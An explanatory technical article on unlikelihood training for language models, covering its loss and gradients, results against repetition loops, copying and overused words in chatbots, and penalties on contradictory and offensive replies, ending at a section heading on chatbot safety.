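# Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of unwanted text in language models

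## Likelihood training and the unlikelihood loss

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability that a language model will produce unwanted text. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Standard training raises the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next in a large body of human writing. Unlikelihood training keeps this and adds a penalty on chosen unwanted tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), at New York University and Facebook AI Research, proposed the method in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition, where models generate the same words over and over. Researchers later applied it to other faults, including chatbots' self-contradictions and offensive replies, using much the same penalty but choosing different tokens to penalise.

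### From scores to text

At each position in a text, the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. A function named the softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With a(i) for the logit of token i, and the sum running over the whole vocabulary:

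p(i) = exp(a(i)) / Σ exp(a(j))

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all four would not change the probabilities. Because the probabilities must sum to one, if one token loses probability, others must gain it.

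Likelihood training uses human text. At each position, the model receives all the preceding tokens from the text, not its own guesses, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The loss at that position is −log p(true token), where the true token is the one that comes next in the text. If the sentence above continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. At a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. Researchers usually report that average as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 25 means that the model predicts the text about as well as an even guess among 25 tokens would.

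A trained model gives only probabilities, so generating text also requires a rule for choosing tokens. Greedy search adds the most probable token at each step, but this can miss the most probable overall text. Suppose "the" has probability 0.5 and its most probable next token has 0.3, while "a" has probability 0.4 and its most probable next token has 0.9. Greedy search chooses "the" and ends up with a pair of probability 0.15, although the pair starting with "a" has probability 0.36. Beam search helps avoid this by keeping several partial texts, for example ten, extending each with every possible token, and retaining the ten most probable results. Both methods are deterministic and look for text of high probability.

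The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to its probability. Drawing from the whole vocabulary works badly because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each very improbable, together have enough probability to turn up often. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced nucleus sampling to exclude these tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen threshold, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set. In the four-word example, a threshold of 0.7 keeps "all" and "the" and rescales their probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43. The set grows as the model spreads probability over more tokens.

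### Repetition in models trained on likelihood alone

For long passages, the most probable text isn't the best text. When Holtzman and colleagues used beam search with GPT-2 Large to continue a story about unicorns in the Andes, the output ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. They also found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. A loop therefore tends to strengthen itself once it has started.

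Welleck and colleagues measured the problem on a 16-layer Transformer (the network design behind most current language models). They trained it on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, treating each word as one token. The model was good by the usual standard, with a perplexity of 25.64 on unseen articles against 24.92 for one of the best systems then available. They gave it 50-word excerpts from articles outside its training data and had it write the next 100 words by greedy search. Then they measured the share of four-word sequences in each continuation that duplicated others in it, which they call seq-rep-4. On the validation articles the average was 43%, or about 42 of the 97 sequences in a continuation, compared with 0.5% in human text. When one excerpt described the languages in a song's lyrics, the model soon began repeating the word "Portuguese"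 and continued to the end.

Welleck and colleagues also tested the model on human-written articles. At each position, they checked whether the model's most probable next token had already occurred in the previous 128 words. It had 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human writer used. (Their validation table puts the human figure at 47.9%; the 49% matches their test set.) The model's own earlier mistakes can't explain this gap, because it was given only human text. Its top predictions also included fewer different words, 11,600 compared with 18,900 in the articles.

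Some of this second gap would appear even if the model's probabilities were perfect. Suppose "the" has already occurred and has a 20% chance of coming next, with the other 80% split among hundreds of new nouns. The most probable token is then always a repeat, though human writers would repeat a word only one time in five. Comparing top predictions with actual words therefore overstates the error in the probabilities, by an amount that Welleck and colleagues did not estimate.

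Welleck and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective, for two reasons. It rewards probability on the true token without requiring that token to rank first, although greedy and beam search depend on the top of the ranking. It also trains the model only to predict the next token of real text, so nothing corrects the errors that build up when the model continues its own output. Holtzman and colleagues had instead blamed the practice of searching for the most probable text. Nucleus sampling follows from that view and reduces repetition, but Welleck and colleagues objected that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and that tasks such as translation still rely on beam search.

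Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced repetitive output to the training data. They sorted each of five datasets by how repetitive its texts were, cut it into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. They argue that unlikelihood training works because it penalises learning the repeats in the data, whether or not the likelihood objective is itself flawed. This seems a fair reply to Welleck and colleagues' strongest evidence, that changing the objective reduced repetition, because a remedy can work without showing what caused the fault.

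Repetition has become less of a problem since 2019, but it persists. Li and colleagues found that greedy continuations from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, repeated 48% of their word pairs. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered the figure to 15%. Fine-tuning instead on instructions they had built from Wikitext-103 raised it to 54%.

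Looping became a problem again with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested such models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. Under greedy search, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would not loop so much more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning.

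They also show how likelihood training can produce such an error. Suppose the training text moves forward 70% of the time and restates an earlier step 30% of the time, and the model can't predict which of five possible moves is the right way forward. The loss is lowest when the model gives each move 14% and restating 30%. Restating is then the most probable single option, so greedy search chooses it every time. When they trained small Transformers on a path-finding puzzle with this structure, greedy search reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing the path at random.

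Random sampling doesn't always prevent repetition loops either. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, under default sampling settings. Prompts for ordinary prose led to loops in 0% of Qwen's outputs and 7% of Llama's, and prompts for structured text in 21% and 16%. They explain that once the repeating token's probability reaches the nucleus sampling threshold, the nucleus contains only that token, so sampling always picks it.

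### The penalty and its candidates

Unlikelihood training acts on the probabilities themselves. At each position it takes a set of negative candidates, the tokens to penalise there, and adds a term for each of them to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(true token) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the negative candidates c, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is ordinary likelihood training. The second, the unlikelihood loss, is close to zero when a candidate is improbable and grows steeply as its probability nears one. For a single candidate, it is 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. The penalty therefore falls mostly on unwanted tokens that the model is likely to produce.

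The penalty's effect depends on the choice of candidates. For repetition, Welleck and colleagues used every earlier token in the context except the true next one. In "the cat sat on the mat", the candidates when predicting "mat" are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". If the next word were "cat" instead, it would not be a candidate, so the loss never penalizes a repeat that the human writer made. The rule needs no human labelling and little computation. It also addresses the overuse of common words, because these are nearly always somewhere in the context.

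However, the rule makes a word such as "of" a candidate at almost every position where it isn't the true next token, including positions where it would be good English. Welleck and colleagues trained on stretches of 1,536 words, so towards the end of a stretch the set can contain hundreds of different words. They rely on the likelihood term to keep the probability of suitable words high. This mostly worked in their experiments, with much less repetition and a small rise in perplexity.

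### What the gradient does to each token

The gradient of the loss determines how training changes each token's logit. Here, the push on a token means the negative of the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit. A positive push raises the logit, and a negative push lowers it.

In a softmax, the derivative of p(i) with respect to token i's own logit is p(i) · (1 − p(i)), and with respect to the logit of another token j it is −p(i) · p(j). Ordinary likelihood training maximizes log p(true), so its gradient is 1 − p(true) on the true token's logit and −p(i) on the logit of every other token i. This pushes the true token's logit up and each other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability.

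For the penalty, take a single candidate with probability p(neg). The derivative of log(1 − p(neg)) with respect to p(neg) is −1/(1 − p(neg)). Multiplying by the softmax derivatives gives a push of −p(neg) on the candidate, where the factor 1 − p(neg) cancels, and a push of +p(i) · r on every other token i. Here r = p(neg)/(1 − p(neg)), the odds of the penalised token. The penalty thus takes from the candidate and gives to all the rest in proportion to the probability they already have, whether or not they are right. Weighting the penalty by α and adding the two parts together:

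- true token: 1 − p(true) · (1 − αr)
- penalised token: −(1 + α) · p(neg)
- any other token: −p(i) · (1 − αr)

In an example with a three-token vocabulary and α = 1, the true token has probability 0.3, the penalised token 0.6 and the remaining token 0.1, so r = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

| Token | Probability | Push, likelihood alone | Push with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.15 |
| Penalised | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
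| Other | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

As intended, the penalty doubles the downward push on the unwanted token and strengthens the upward push on the true one. But it also changes the third token's push from downward to upward. That token's logit now rises only because it isn't the penalised token, even though the text did not continue with it and it might be ungrammatical at that point.

These pushes act on logits, and probabilities change a little differently. If one step moves each logit by a tenth of its push, likelihood training alone raises the third token's probability from 10% to 10.04%, because the penalised token's logit falls faster than the third token's. With the penalty, the probability rises to 10.37%, a gain more than eight times as large.

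The sign changes when αr exceeds 1, that is, when p(neg) is greater than 1/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 0.5, the value Welleck and colleagues give. When p(neg) is below the threshold, the other tokens' logits still fall, but more slowly than under likelihood alone. A larger α lowers the threshold, for example to 0.25 at α = 3. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) derives the same formula while comparing several methods that learn from good and bad examples.

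*Straight to the Gradient* (2021), which proposes a rival method, criticises how the loss affects the true token above this threshold. In ordinary training, the push on the true token weakens as its probability grows, so learning settles down. Above the threshold, the push strengthens instead. With the penalised token at 0.6, the push on the true token is 1.05 when its own probability is 0.1, and 1.15 when it is 0.3. The algebra is correct, but the problem looks limited. The push is still in the right direction, and with α = 1 the problem can arise only when the true token is below 0.5. The ordinary pattern returns once the penalised token also falls below 0.5.

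Another concern is that r has no upper limit. It is 1.5 when the penalised token has probability 0.6, and 99 when it has probability 0.99. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) identifies this factor as a source of instability in training. The logit gradients remain bounded, however. When the penalised token has probability 0.99, the other tokens share the remaining 0.01, so the gradients raising their logits total 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, the same size as the gradient lowering the penalised token's logit. The direction of the update does become extreme, because nearly all of the upward gradient goes to tokens to which the model had assigned very low probability.

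With several candidates, the odds add up, so the threshold of 0.5 no longer applies to each candidate separately. Two candidates with probability 0.35 each have odds of 0.54, which add up to 1.08, so with α = 1 the logits of the unpenalised tokens already rise. One candidate can also raise another's logit. If the first has probability 0.8 and the second 0.05, the first has odds of 4, and the update to the second's logit is proportional to −0.05 · (1 + 1 − 4), or +0.1. The loss then raises the logit of a token it is meant to suppress, until the first candidate's probability falls below two thirds. Distributions this lopsided are typical when a model is caught in a loop, where each repetition makes the next more probable.

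## Penalising repetition, copying and overused words

The token-level penalty applies while the model trains on human-written articles. Those articles almost never contain loops, so this training never covers the case the model handles worst, which is continuing its own repetitive text. Welleck and colleagues therefore added sequence-level training, in which the model generates text and is penalised for the repetition in it.

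### Training on the model's own text

Sequence-level training starts from a model already trained to predict text. For each update, the model receives 50 words from a training article and continues them for 100 words by greedy search. A program then finds n-grams (runs of n words) in the continuation that have occurred before, and marks every word of the later copy as a negative candidate. The loss is the unlikelihood loss summed over these words.

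One of the baseline model's continuations repeated "We're going to crash" to the end. The first copy would incur no penalty, but every word of the second would. Even its opening "We" would be penalised, because the program checks the finished continuation, including the words that follow "We".

This loss has no likelihood term, because text the model generated has no true next word. To keep the model accurate on human text, Welleck and colleagues gave each update an even chance of using this loss or ordinary training. The sequence-level updates are slow because the model has to generate text for them, but 1,500 updates in total were enough, compared with up to 150,000 in the original training.

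The table gives their results on the Wikitext-103 test articles for the 16-layer Transformer. Repetition is seq-rep-4, the share of duplicate four-word sequences.

| Training | Repetition, greedy search | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
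| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level stage produces most of the improvement, and the token-level penalty causes the small rise in perplexity. Beam search repeats more than greedy search in the ordinary model but less after sequence-level training, even though that training used only greedy search. With both penalties and beam search, the continuations contained 19,100 different words, compared with 9,500 for the ordinary model and 19,800 for the human text.

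Sequence-level training alone hardly changed the model's predictions on human articles. Its most probable next word was a repeat 60.9% of the time, down from 62.7% before the training, compared with 48.7% for the words the human writers used. The training removed most of the looping but little of this gap between the model and human writers, so the gap probably doesn't cause the loops.

Welleck and colleagues also reduced repetition by penalising a random 10% of the generated words instead of the repeated ones. Greedy repetition on the validation articles fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalised actual repeats. Random penalties probably worked because loops fill much of the ordinary model's output, and the penalty is strongest on words to which the model gives high probability, as it does inside a loop. Penalising 90% of the words did not help greedy search, and halved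 the number of different words it produced.

The method also worked on GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI had already trained on web text. Greedy repetition fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning on Wikitext-103 lowered it only to 46.0%. Perplexity was 18.49, better than the original GPT-2's 20.75 but worse than the 15.82 from ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gap between the two fine-tuned models may come from the training schedule, because only about half the updates in the unlikelihood run trained the model to predict articles. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, however, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on the same articles and got a better perplexity with sequence-level unlikelihood (13.3) than with likelihood alone (13.8).

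Lagutin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. They gave each greedy continuation a reward of one minus its seq-rep-4, and trained the model to make continuations with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. On the small GPT-2, this reduced greedy repetition from 5.6% to between 0.5% and 0.9% and left perplexity about the same. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, it made no difference because repetition was already about 0.6%.

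### Comparison with sampling and blocking

Changing how the model generates text can also reduce repetition, and it takes less compute than unlikelihood training. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 reduced the ordinary Wikitext-103 model's repetition to 1.5%, about the same as the best unlikelihood model with beam search. Beam blocking, another common method, stops beam search from repeating any n-gram. This removes loops, but also legitimate repeats such as a person's full name.

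Welleck and colleagues reported that their method outperformed both nucleus sampling and 4-gram beam blocking. They showed crowdworkers the start of an article with two continuations and asked which was more natural. The model with both penalties beat the ordinary model with beam search by 41 judgements to 9. It also beat nucleus sampling by 47 to 33 (59%) and 4-gram beam blocking by 50 to 34 (60%), but these last two results are not statistically significant. If the workers had no preference, a split at least as uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven for nucleus sampling and one time in ten for beam blocking.

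The claim depends more on a second group, language researchers who did not know which model had written each text. They preferred the unlikelihood model to nucleus sampling by 30 to 6 and to beam blocking by 25 to 9, and both differences were significant. The margins are large, but they come from only 70 judgements by people in the same field. Crowdworkers still preferred the human continuation to the unlikelihood model's by 46 to 26.

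*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives more reason for doubt. Xu and colleagues retrained the same models three times each and found similar drops in repetition under greedy decoding, from 44.2% to 28.3% with the token-level penalty and to 7.6% with the token-level and sequence-level penalties together. They also measured MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles human writing on a scale from 0 to 1. Under greedy decoding, it rose from 0.34 to 0.57 with the token-level penalty, but only to 0.48 with both penalties, because the text often had little to do with the article it was continuing. Under nucleus sampling, the ordinary and unlikelihood models all scored 0.94. On this measure, sampling improved the text far more than the penalty did, though Xu and colleagues did not test beam search, which Welleck and colleagues had used for their human comparisons.

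A comparison on GPT-2 Medium at first seems to favour unlikelihood over blocking. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the model to write the next sentence of a text. Their repetition score combines the counts of repeated n-grams of one to five words, including those copied from the preceding text. Their F1 score measures word overlap between the generated text and the human one, from 0 to 1.

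| Method | Repeat score | F1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 74.75 | 0.117 | 50.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.08 | 0.114 | 37.2 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.30 | 0.119 | 29.7 |
| DIRECTOR, best version | 20.50 | 0.115 | 30.3 |
| 3-gram beam blocking | 20.99 | 0.115 | 44.2 |

Sequence-level unlikelihood has the lowest score, but it also produced the shortest text, which leaves less room for repeats. Its score per token is 0.55, against 0.48 for beam blocking and 1.47 for ordinary GPT-2. Dividing by length is only a rough correction, since repeats build up faster as a text gets longer. When Arora and colleagues made a version of DIRECTOR write 52 tokens every time, its score rose to 35.95, so length clearly matters. Sequence-level unlikelihood is therefore about as good as beam blocking here, with the advantage that the model can still repeat a phrase when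 it should.

### Copying and overused words in dialogue

Chatbots also copy from the conversation so far. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the sequence-level method to copying by changing where the program looks for repeats. Their copying rule treats a token in the model's reply as a negative candidate if it belongs to an n-gram that already appears in the context (the earlier conversation and any background text supplied with it). Their repetition rule does the same if the n-gram appears earlier in the same reply.

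They tested the rules on a Transformer pre-trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. On ConvAI2, a set of conversations between people playing short assigned personas, using both rules cut the share of copied n-grams from 11.3% to 3.5% and of repeated n-grams from 2.1% to 0.2%. Perplexity barely changed, and F1 fell from 0.199 to 0.193. The largest effect was on ELI5, where the model writes long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The repetition rule alone cut repeated n-grams from 61.7% to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% in human answers, and raised F1 from 0.130 to 0.183. Human evaluators also judged these answers significantly better.

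Copying is harder to penalise because some of it is useful. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker can draw on passages from Wikipedia, and 16.0% of the n-grams in human replies come from the context. For the ordinary model, the figure was 44.1%. The copying rule reduced this to 22.9%, but F1 fell from 0.368 to 0.346 and repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Using both rules cut repetition to 0.9% but left copying at 31.3%.

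For overused words, Li, Roller and colleagues made every generated token a candidate and varied the strength of the penalty. The weight for a word c is

β(c) = p_model(c) · log(p_model(c) / p_human(c))

where p_model(c) is the word's share of all the tokens in the model's recent replies and p_human(c) is its share in human replies. The penalty applies only to words the model uses more than people do. If a word makes up 3% of the model's tokens and 2% of people's, its weight is 0.03 × log 1.5, or about 0.012. A word at 0.03% and 0.02% is just as overused in relative terms, but has a weight a hundred times smaller. The penalty thus falls mainly on common words. Because all the weights are small, the overall multiplier α has to be large, and Li, Roller and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000.

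They sorted the vocabulary into four classes by how often people use each word, so that the classes account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human usage. The table shows how the words in ConvAI2 replies divide among these classes.

| Model | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Likelihood only | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 | 0.199 |
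| Unlikelihood, α = 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 11.9 | 0.201 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 | 0.190 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 | 0.174 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.5 | 42.5% | 32.2% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 11.4 | 0.160 |

At α = 1,000 the model uses frequent words as often as people do, but perplexity has risen by a quarter. Much of the drop in frequent words has been made up by medium words, which are now overused, while the rarest are still well short of 10%. This fits the gradient, since the penalty most increases the probability of words that are already fairly probable. When Li, Roller and colleagues asked people which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, the models with α = 10 and α = 100 beat the ordinary one significantly, but those with α = 1 and α = 1,000 did not. The model that best matched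 human word frequencies was therefore not the best chatbot.

Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.5 gives a similar mix of words to α = 100, with a lower F1. Sampling from the whole vocabulary matches all four human shares almost exactly, but F1 falls to 0.141. But F1 is a harsh test of sampling because it compares each reply with a single human one, so a good but unusual reply scores badly.

### The dispute over the cause

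Welleck and colleagues concluded that the likelihood objective itself is at fault. Li, Lan and colleagues call this explanation superficial and trace repetition to the training data. To test the explanation, they kept the likelihood loss but hid repeated n-grams at random, at a rate of 60%, from GPT-2's attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier words) while training it on Wikitext-103, so that the model had less help from repeats when predicting the next word. Repetition under greedy decoding fell from 32.6% to 2.1%, whereas token-level unlikelihood in the same set-up reduced it only to 22.9%.

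This is good evidence that likelihood training doesn't have to produce loops. It is weaker evidence that repeats in the data are the whole cause, because hiding an equal number of random words also reduced repetition, to 22.7%. About a third of the improvement therefore didn't depend on hiding repeats specifically. Hiding the repeats also raised perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26, far more than unlikelihood training does. Names and topic words recur in real articles, so a model that can't use their earlier occurrences predicts worse.

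Xu and colleagues looked instead at why loops continue. Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that a phrase grows more probable each time it recurs, and Xu and colleagues measured this by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the words had become more probable, and the average probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off. Only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before, so the model can't simply be copying a common habit of human writers.

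A model may learn to repeat itself from its training data. Li, Lan and colleagues point out that topic words in ordinary articles are more predictable at their second appearance than at their first, so training on such articles can teach a model to expect earlier words to recur. An experiment by Pipis and colleagues suggests that this might take very little data. They trained a model on a path-finding puzzle in which one example in a thousand was a pure loop. The model behaved normally at first, but once it started to loop, its probability of continuing to loop rose towards one.

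Xu and colleagues designed a remedy for this self-reinforcement, which they call DITTO. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the model's input, and train the model to make each copy less probable than the last. For a token with probability p(n) in copy n, the loss is

−log(1 − |p(n) − λ · p(n−1)|)

With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the probability halves at every repetition. With λ = 0, it would be the ordinary unlikelihood loss. Under greedy search, DITTO left more repetition than the two unlikelihood penalties used together (22.0% against 7.6%), but its text was better by other measures. Its MAUVE score was 0.77 against 0.48, its perplexity was lower than the ordinary model's, and evaluators preferred it 65% of the time. Xu and colleagues also fed repeated sentences to the unlikelihood models and found that the probabilities still rose with each copy.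 Unlikelihood training had made the models less likely to start repeating, but no less likely to continue once they had started.

The three explanations are compatible. Repeats in the data help teach a model to copy from its context, and self-reinforcement turns an accidental repeat into a loop. The likelihood loss doesn't discourage these loops because it is never computed on the model's own output. But the likelihood objective can't be the whole cause if the same loss produces little repetition once the repeats in the data are hidden.

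### Repetition in current models

Loops are now mostly a problem of long reasoning and of smaller open models. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, chosen to provoke loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, looped on 50% of them, and Qwen3-32B on 31%. Two leading closed models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5% when reasoning at length, nearly always by repeating digits. Neither looped on problems from a mathematics contest.

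Duan and colleagues also found that reasoning models often make the same few points in different words, and their internal states begin to cycle, before their sentences become identical. A program that counts n-grams would miss this earlier stage.

Many people who run open models use penalties during generation instead of retraining. A popular penalty called DRY lowers the logit of any token that would extend a copy of earlier text, by an amount that grows exponentially with the copy's length. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count of that length at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so lists and structured data can still loop. Chen and Wang added a term to DRY that grows with the number of times a passage has recurred, which reduced loops from 167 to 34 in 1,800 structured outputs from five models. They also found that DRY's original term lowers accuracy on mathematics problems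 by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, presumably because calculations often have to repeat earlier expressions exactly. Their new term alone left accuracy unchanged. However, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that strengthening a repetition penalty for a 26-billion-parameter model increased tight loops on one prompt from 2 in 8 outputs to 7 in 8, although more of the outputs ended naturally.

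Developers also train against loops directly. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a small reasoning model's loop rate was 15.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 4.3% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 0.4% after reinforcement learning. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a newer method that, like sequence-level unlikelihood, starts from the model's own loops. It acts only on the token that begins the loop and trains the model to prefer specific, coherent alternatives there, whereas unlikelihood training penalises every token of the repeat and leaves the choice of replacement to the model's existing probabilities. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the newer method reduced looping in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model from 10.2% to 1.4%, and test scores rose. *Jais 3* (2026) applies it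 to all six sizes of a family of Arabic-centred models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

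## Penalising contradictory and offensive replies

A program can find repeated phrases by comparing strings of words, but people, or a classifier trained on their labels, must label contradictions and insults. The labels usually apply to whole replies, while the unlikelihood loss applies to single tokens, so researchers also need a rule for which tokens of a bad reply to penalise.

### Contradictions

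Li, Roller and colleagues used the simplest rule, which was to apply the unlikelihood loss to every token of a contradictory reply. They also trained the model by likelihood on acceptable replies. If a chatbot has already written that it dislikes running, the unlikelihood loss penalises "I" and "running" as well as "love" in the reply "I love running". The likelihood term should keep the harmless words probable, because they also occur in many acceptable replies.

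The labels came from Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs from conversations between people playing assigned personas. Each label marks the second sentence as entailed by the first (following from it), contradicting it, or neutral. Li, Roller and colleagues counted entailed and neutral sentences as acceptable, which gave them about 310,000 acceptable pairs and 110,000 contradictions for training. They then measured the model's perplexity on new sentences, first with a single sentence as context and then with a full dialogue, including the persona and earlier turns.

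| Sentence to predict | Single sentence, likelihood only | Single sentence, unlikelihood | Full dialogue, likelihood only | Full dialogue, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | – | – |
| Follows, from another conversation | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Contradiction | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |

With a single sentence as context, the ordinary model gave contradictions much lower perplexity than neutral sentences. Li, Roller and colleagues think this is because contradictions share many words with the sentence they contradict. A perplexity of 12.5 corresponds to an average probability of about 8% per token, and 248.9 to about 0.4%. The neutral sentence had lower perplexity than the contradiction in 18% of comparisons before unlikelihood training and 78% afterwards. Perplexity on ordinary conversation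 rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

The 18% figure understates the ordinary model's ability to avoid contradictions. A neutral sentence can be about almost anything, so it is hard to predict even for a model that can detect contradictions. A fairer comparison uses a sentence that follows from the context and comes from the same conversation. The ordinary model ranked that sentence above a contradiction 72% of the time, and the unlikelihood model did so 96% of the time.

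The model learned to use the context rather than simply avoiding certain sentences. After a speaker said they did not like running, the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9, and that of "I despise running" fell from 29.9 to 9.4. With "not" removed from the context, "I love running" fell to 3.1 and "I despise running" rose to 247.1. The effect was weaker when the contradiction was in a number. After a speaker mentioned 12 years in real estate, the perplexity of a sentence giving fifteen years rose only from 3.1 to 17.6.

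The improvement was smaller with full dialogues, where the model preferred neutral sentences to contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. The contradicted statement may be many turns back, and the model first has to find it.

These experiments have two limits. The ordinary model was not trained on Dialogue NLI, so some of the gain may come from likelihood training on the acceptable pairs. Li, Roller and colleagues scored only sentences that they supplied and did not count contradictions in the model's own replies, which matters because a model can give a low probability to one contradictory sentence and still write another.

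Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) did examine generated replies in *The Cringe Loss*, which proposes a rival to unlikelihood training. They used DECODE, a dataset in which people had labelled replies as contradictory or not. A classifier rated 79.3% of the ordinary model's replies as free of contradiction, compared with 92.3% after unlikelihood training, with no change in F1. This is better evidence that unlikelihood training reduces contradictions in practice, although it depends on the classifier's accuracy.

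### Negative training against malicious sentences

Penalties on offensive text predate unlikelihood training. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) appeared in March 2019, five months before Welleck and colleagues' paper. He and Glass wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and trained chatbots not to produce them. Their update directly lowers log p of the whole sentence, a method now often called gradient ascent on unwanted text. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, this penalty has no lower limit. They alternated these updates with ordinary likelihood training to preserve the model's other abilities.

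The test used an automatic search to find inputs likely to provoke each sentence. A sentence counted as a hit if the model gave every word in it more than the average probability it gave to words in real replies. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the hit rate for 500 malicious sentences outside the training list fell from 12.6% to 2%, while perplexity rose only from 59.5 to 60.4. On film subtitles, the hit rate fell from 36.6% to 12.2%. Adding 2,000 automatic paraphrases to the training list lowered the rates further, to 0% on the chats and 6% on the subtitles.

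The unseen sentences were similar to the training ones, though. The training list had "you are stupid" and "i will kill you", and the test list had "you are so stupid" and "i 'm going to kill you". The results show that the training carries over to rewordings, but they are little evidence that it works on different kinds of insults. A hit means only that random sampling could plausibly produce the sentence after a hostile input. Under greedy search, the ordinary models produced very few of the listed sentences.

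He and Glass found that the method also penalised common words. "You" appears in most insults, so the model sometimes gave it a low probability in ordinary conversation. They therefore exempted "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the end-of-sentence marker. For "i hate you", the negative update then applied only to "hate".

He and Glass ran into the same problem when they used negative training against dull replies. On telephone conversations, a single reply made up 37.4% of the ordinary model's output, and negative training cut the share of the most frequent reply to 9.8%. But every penalised reply contained the end marker, so the model learned to avoid ending its sentences and wrote long, ungrammatical ones. Exempting the marker made the replies far too short, so they settled on giving it a tenth of the normal penalty.

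### Chatbot safety in 2020 and 2021

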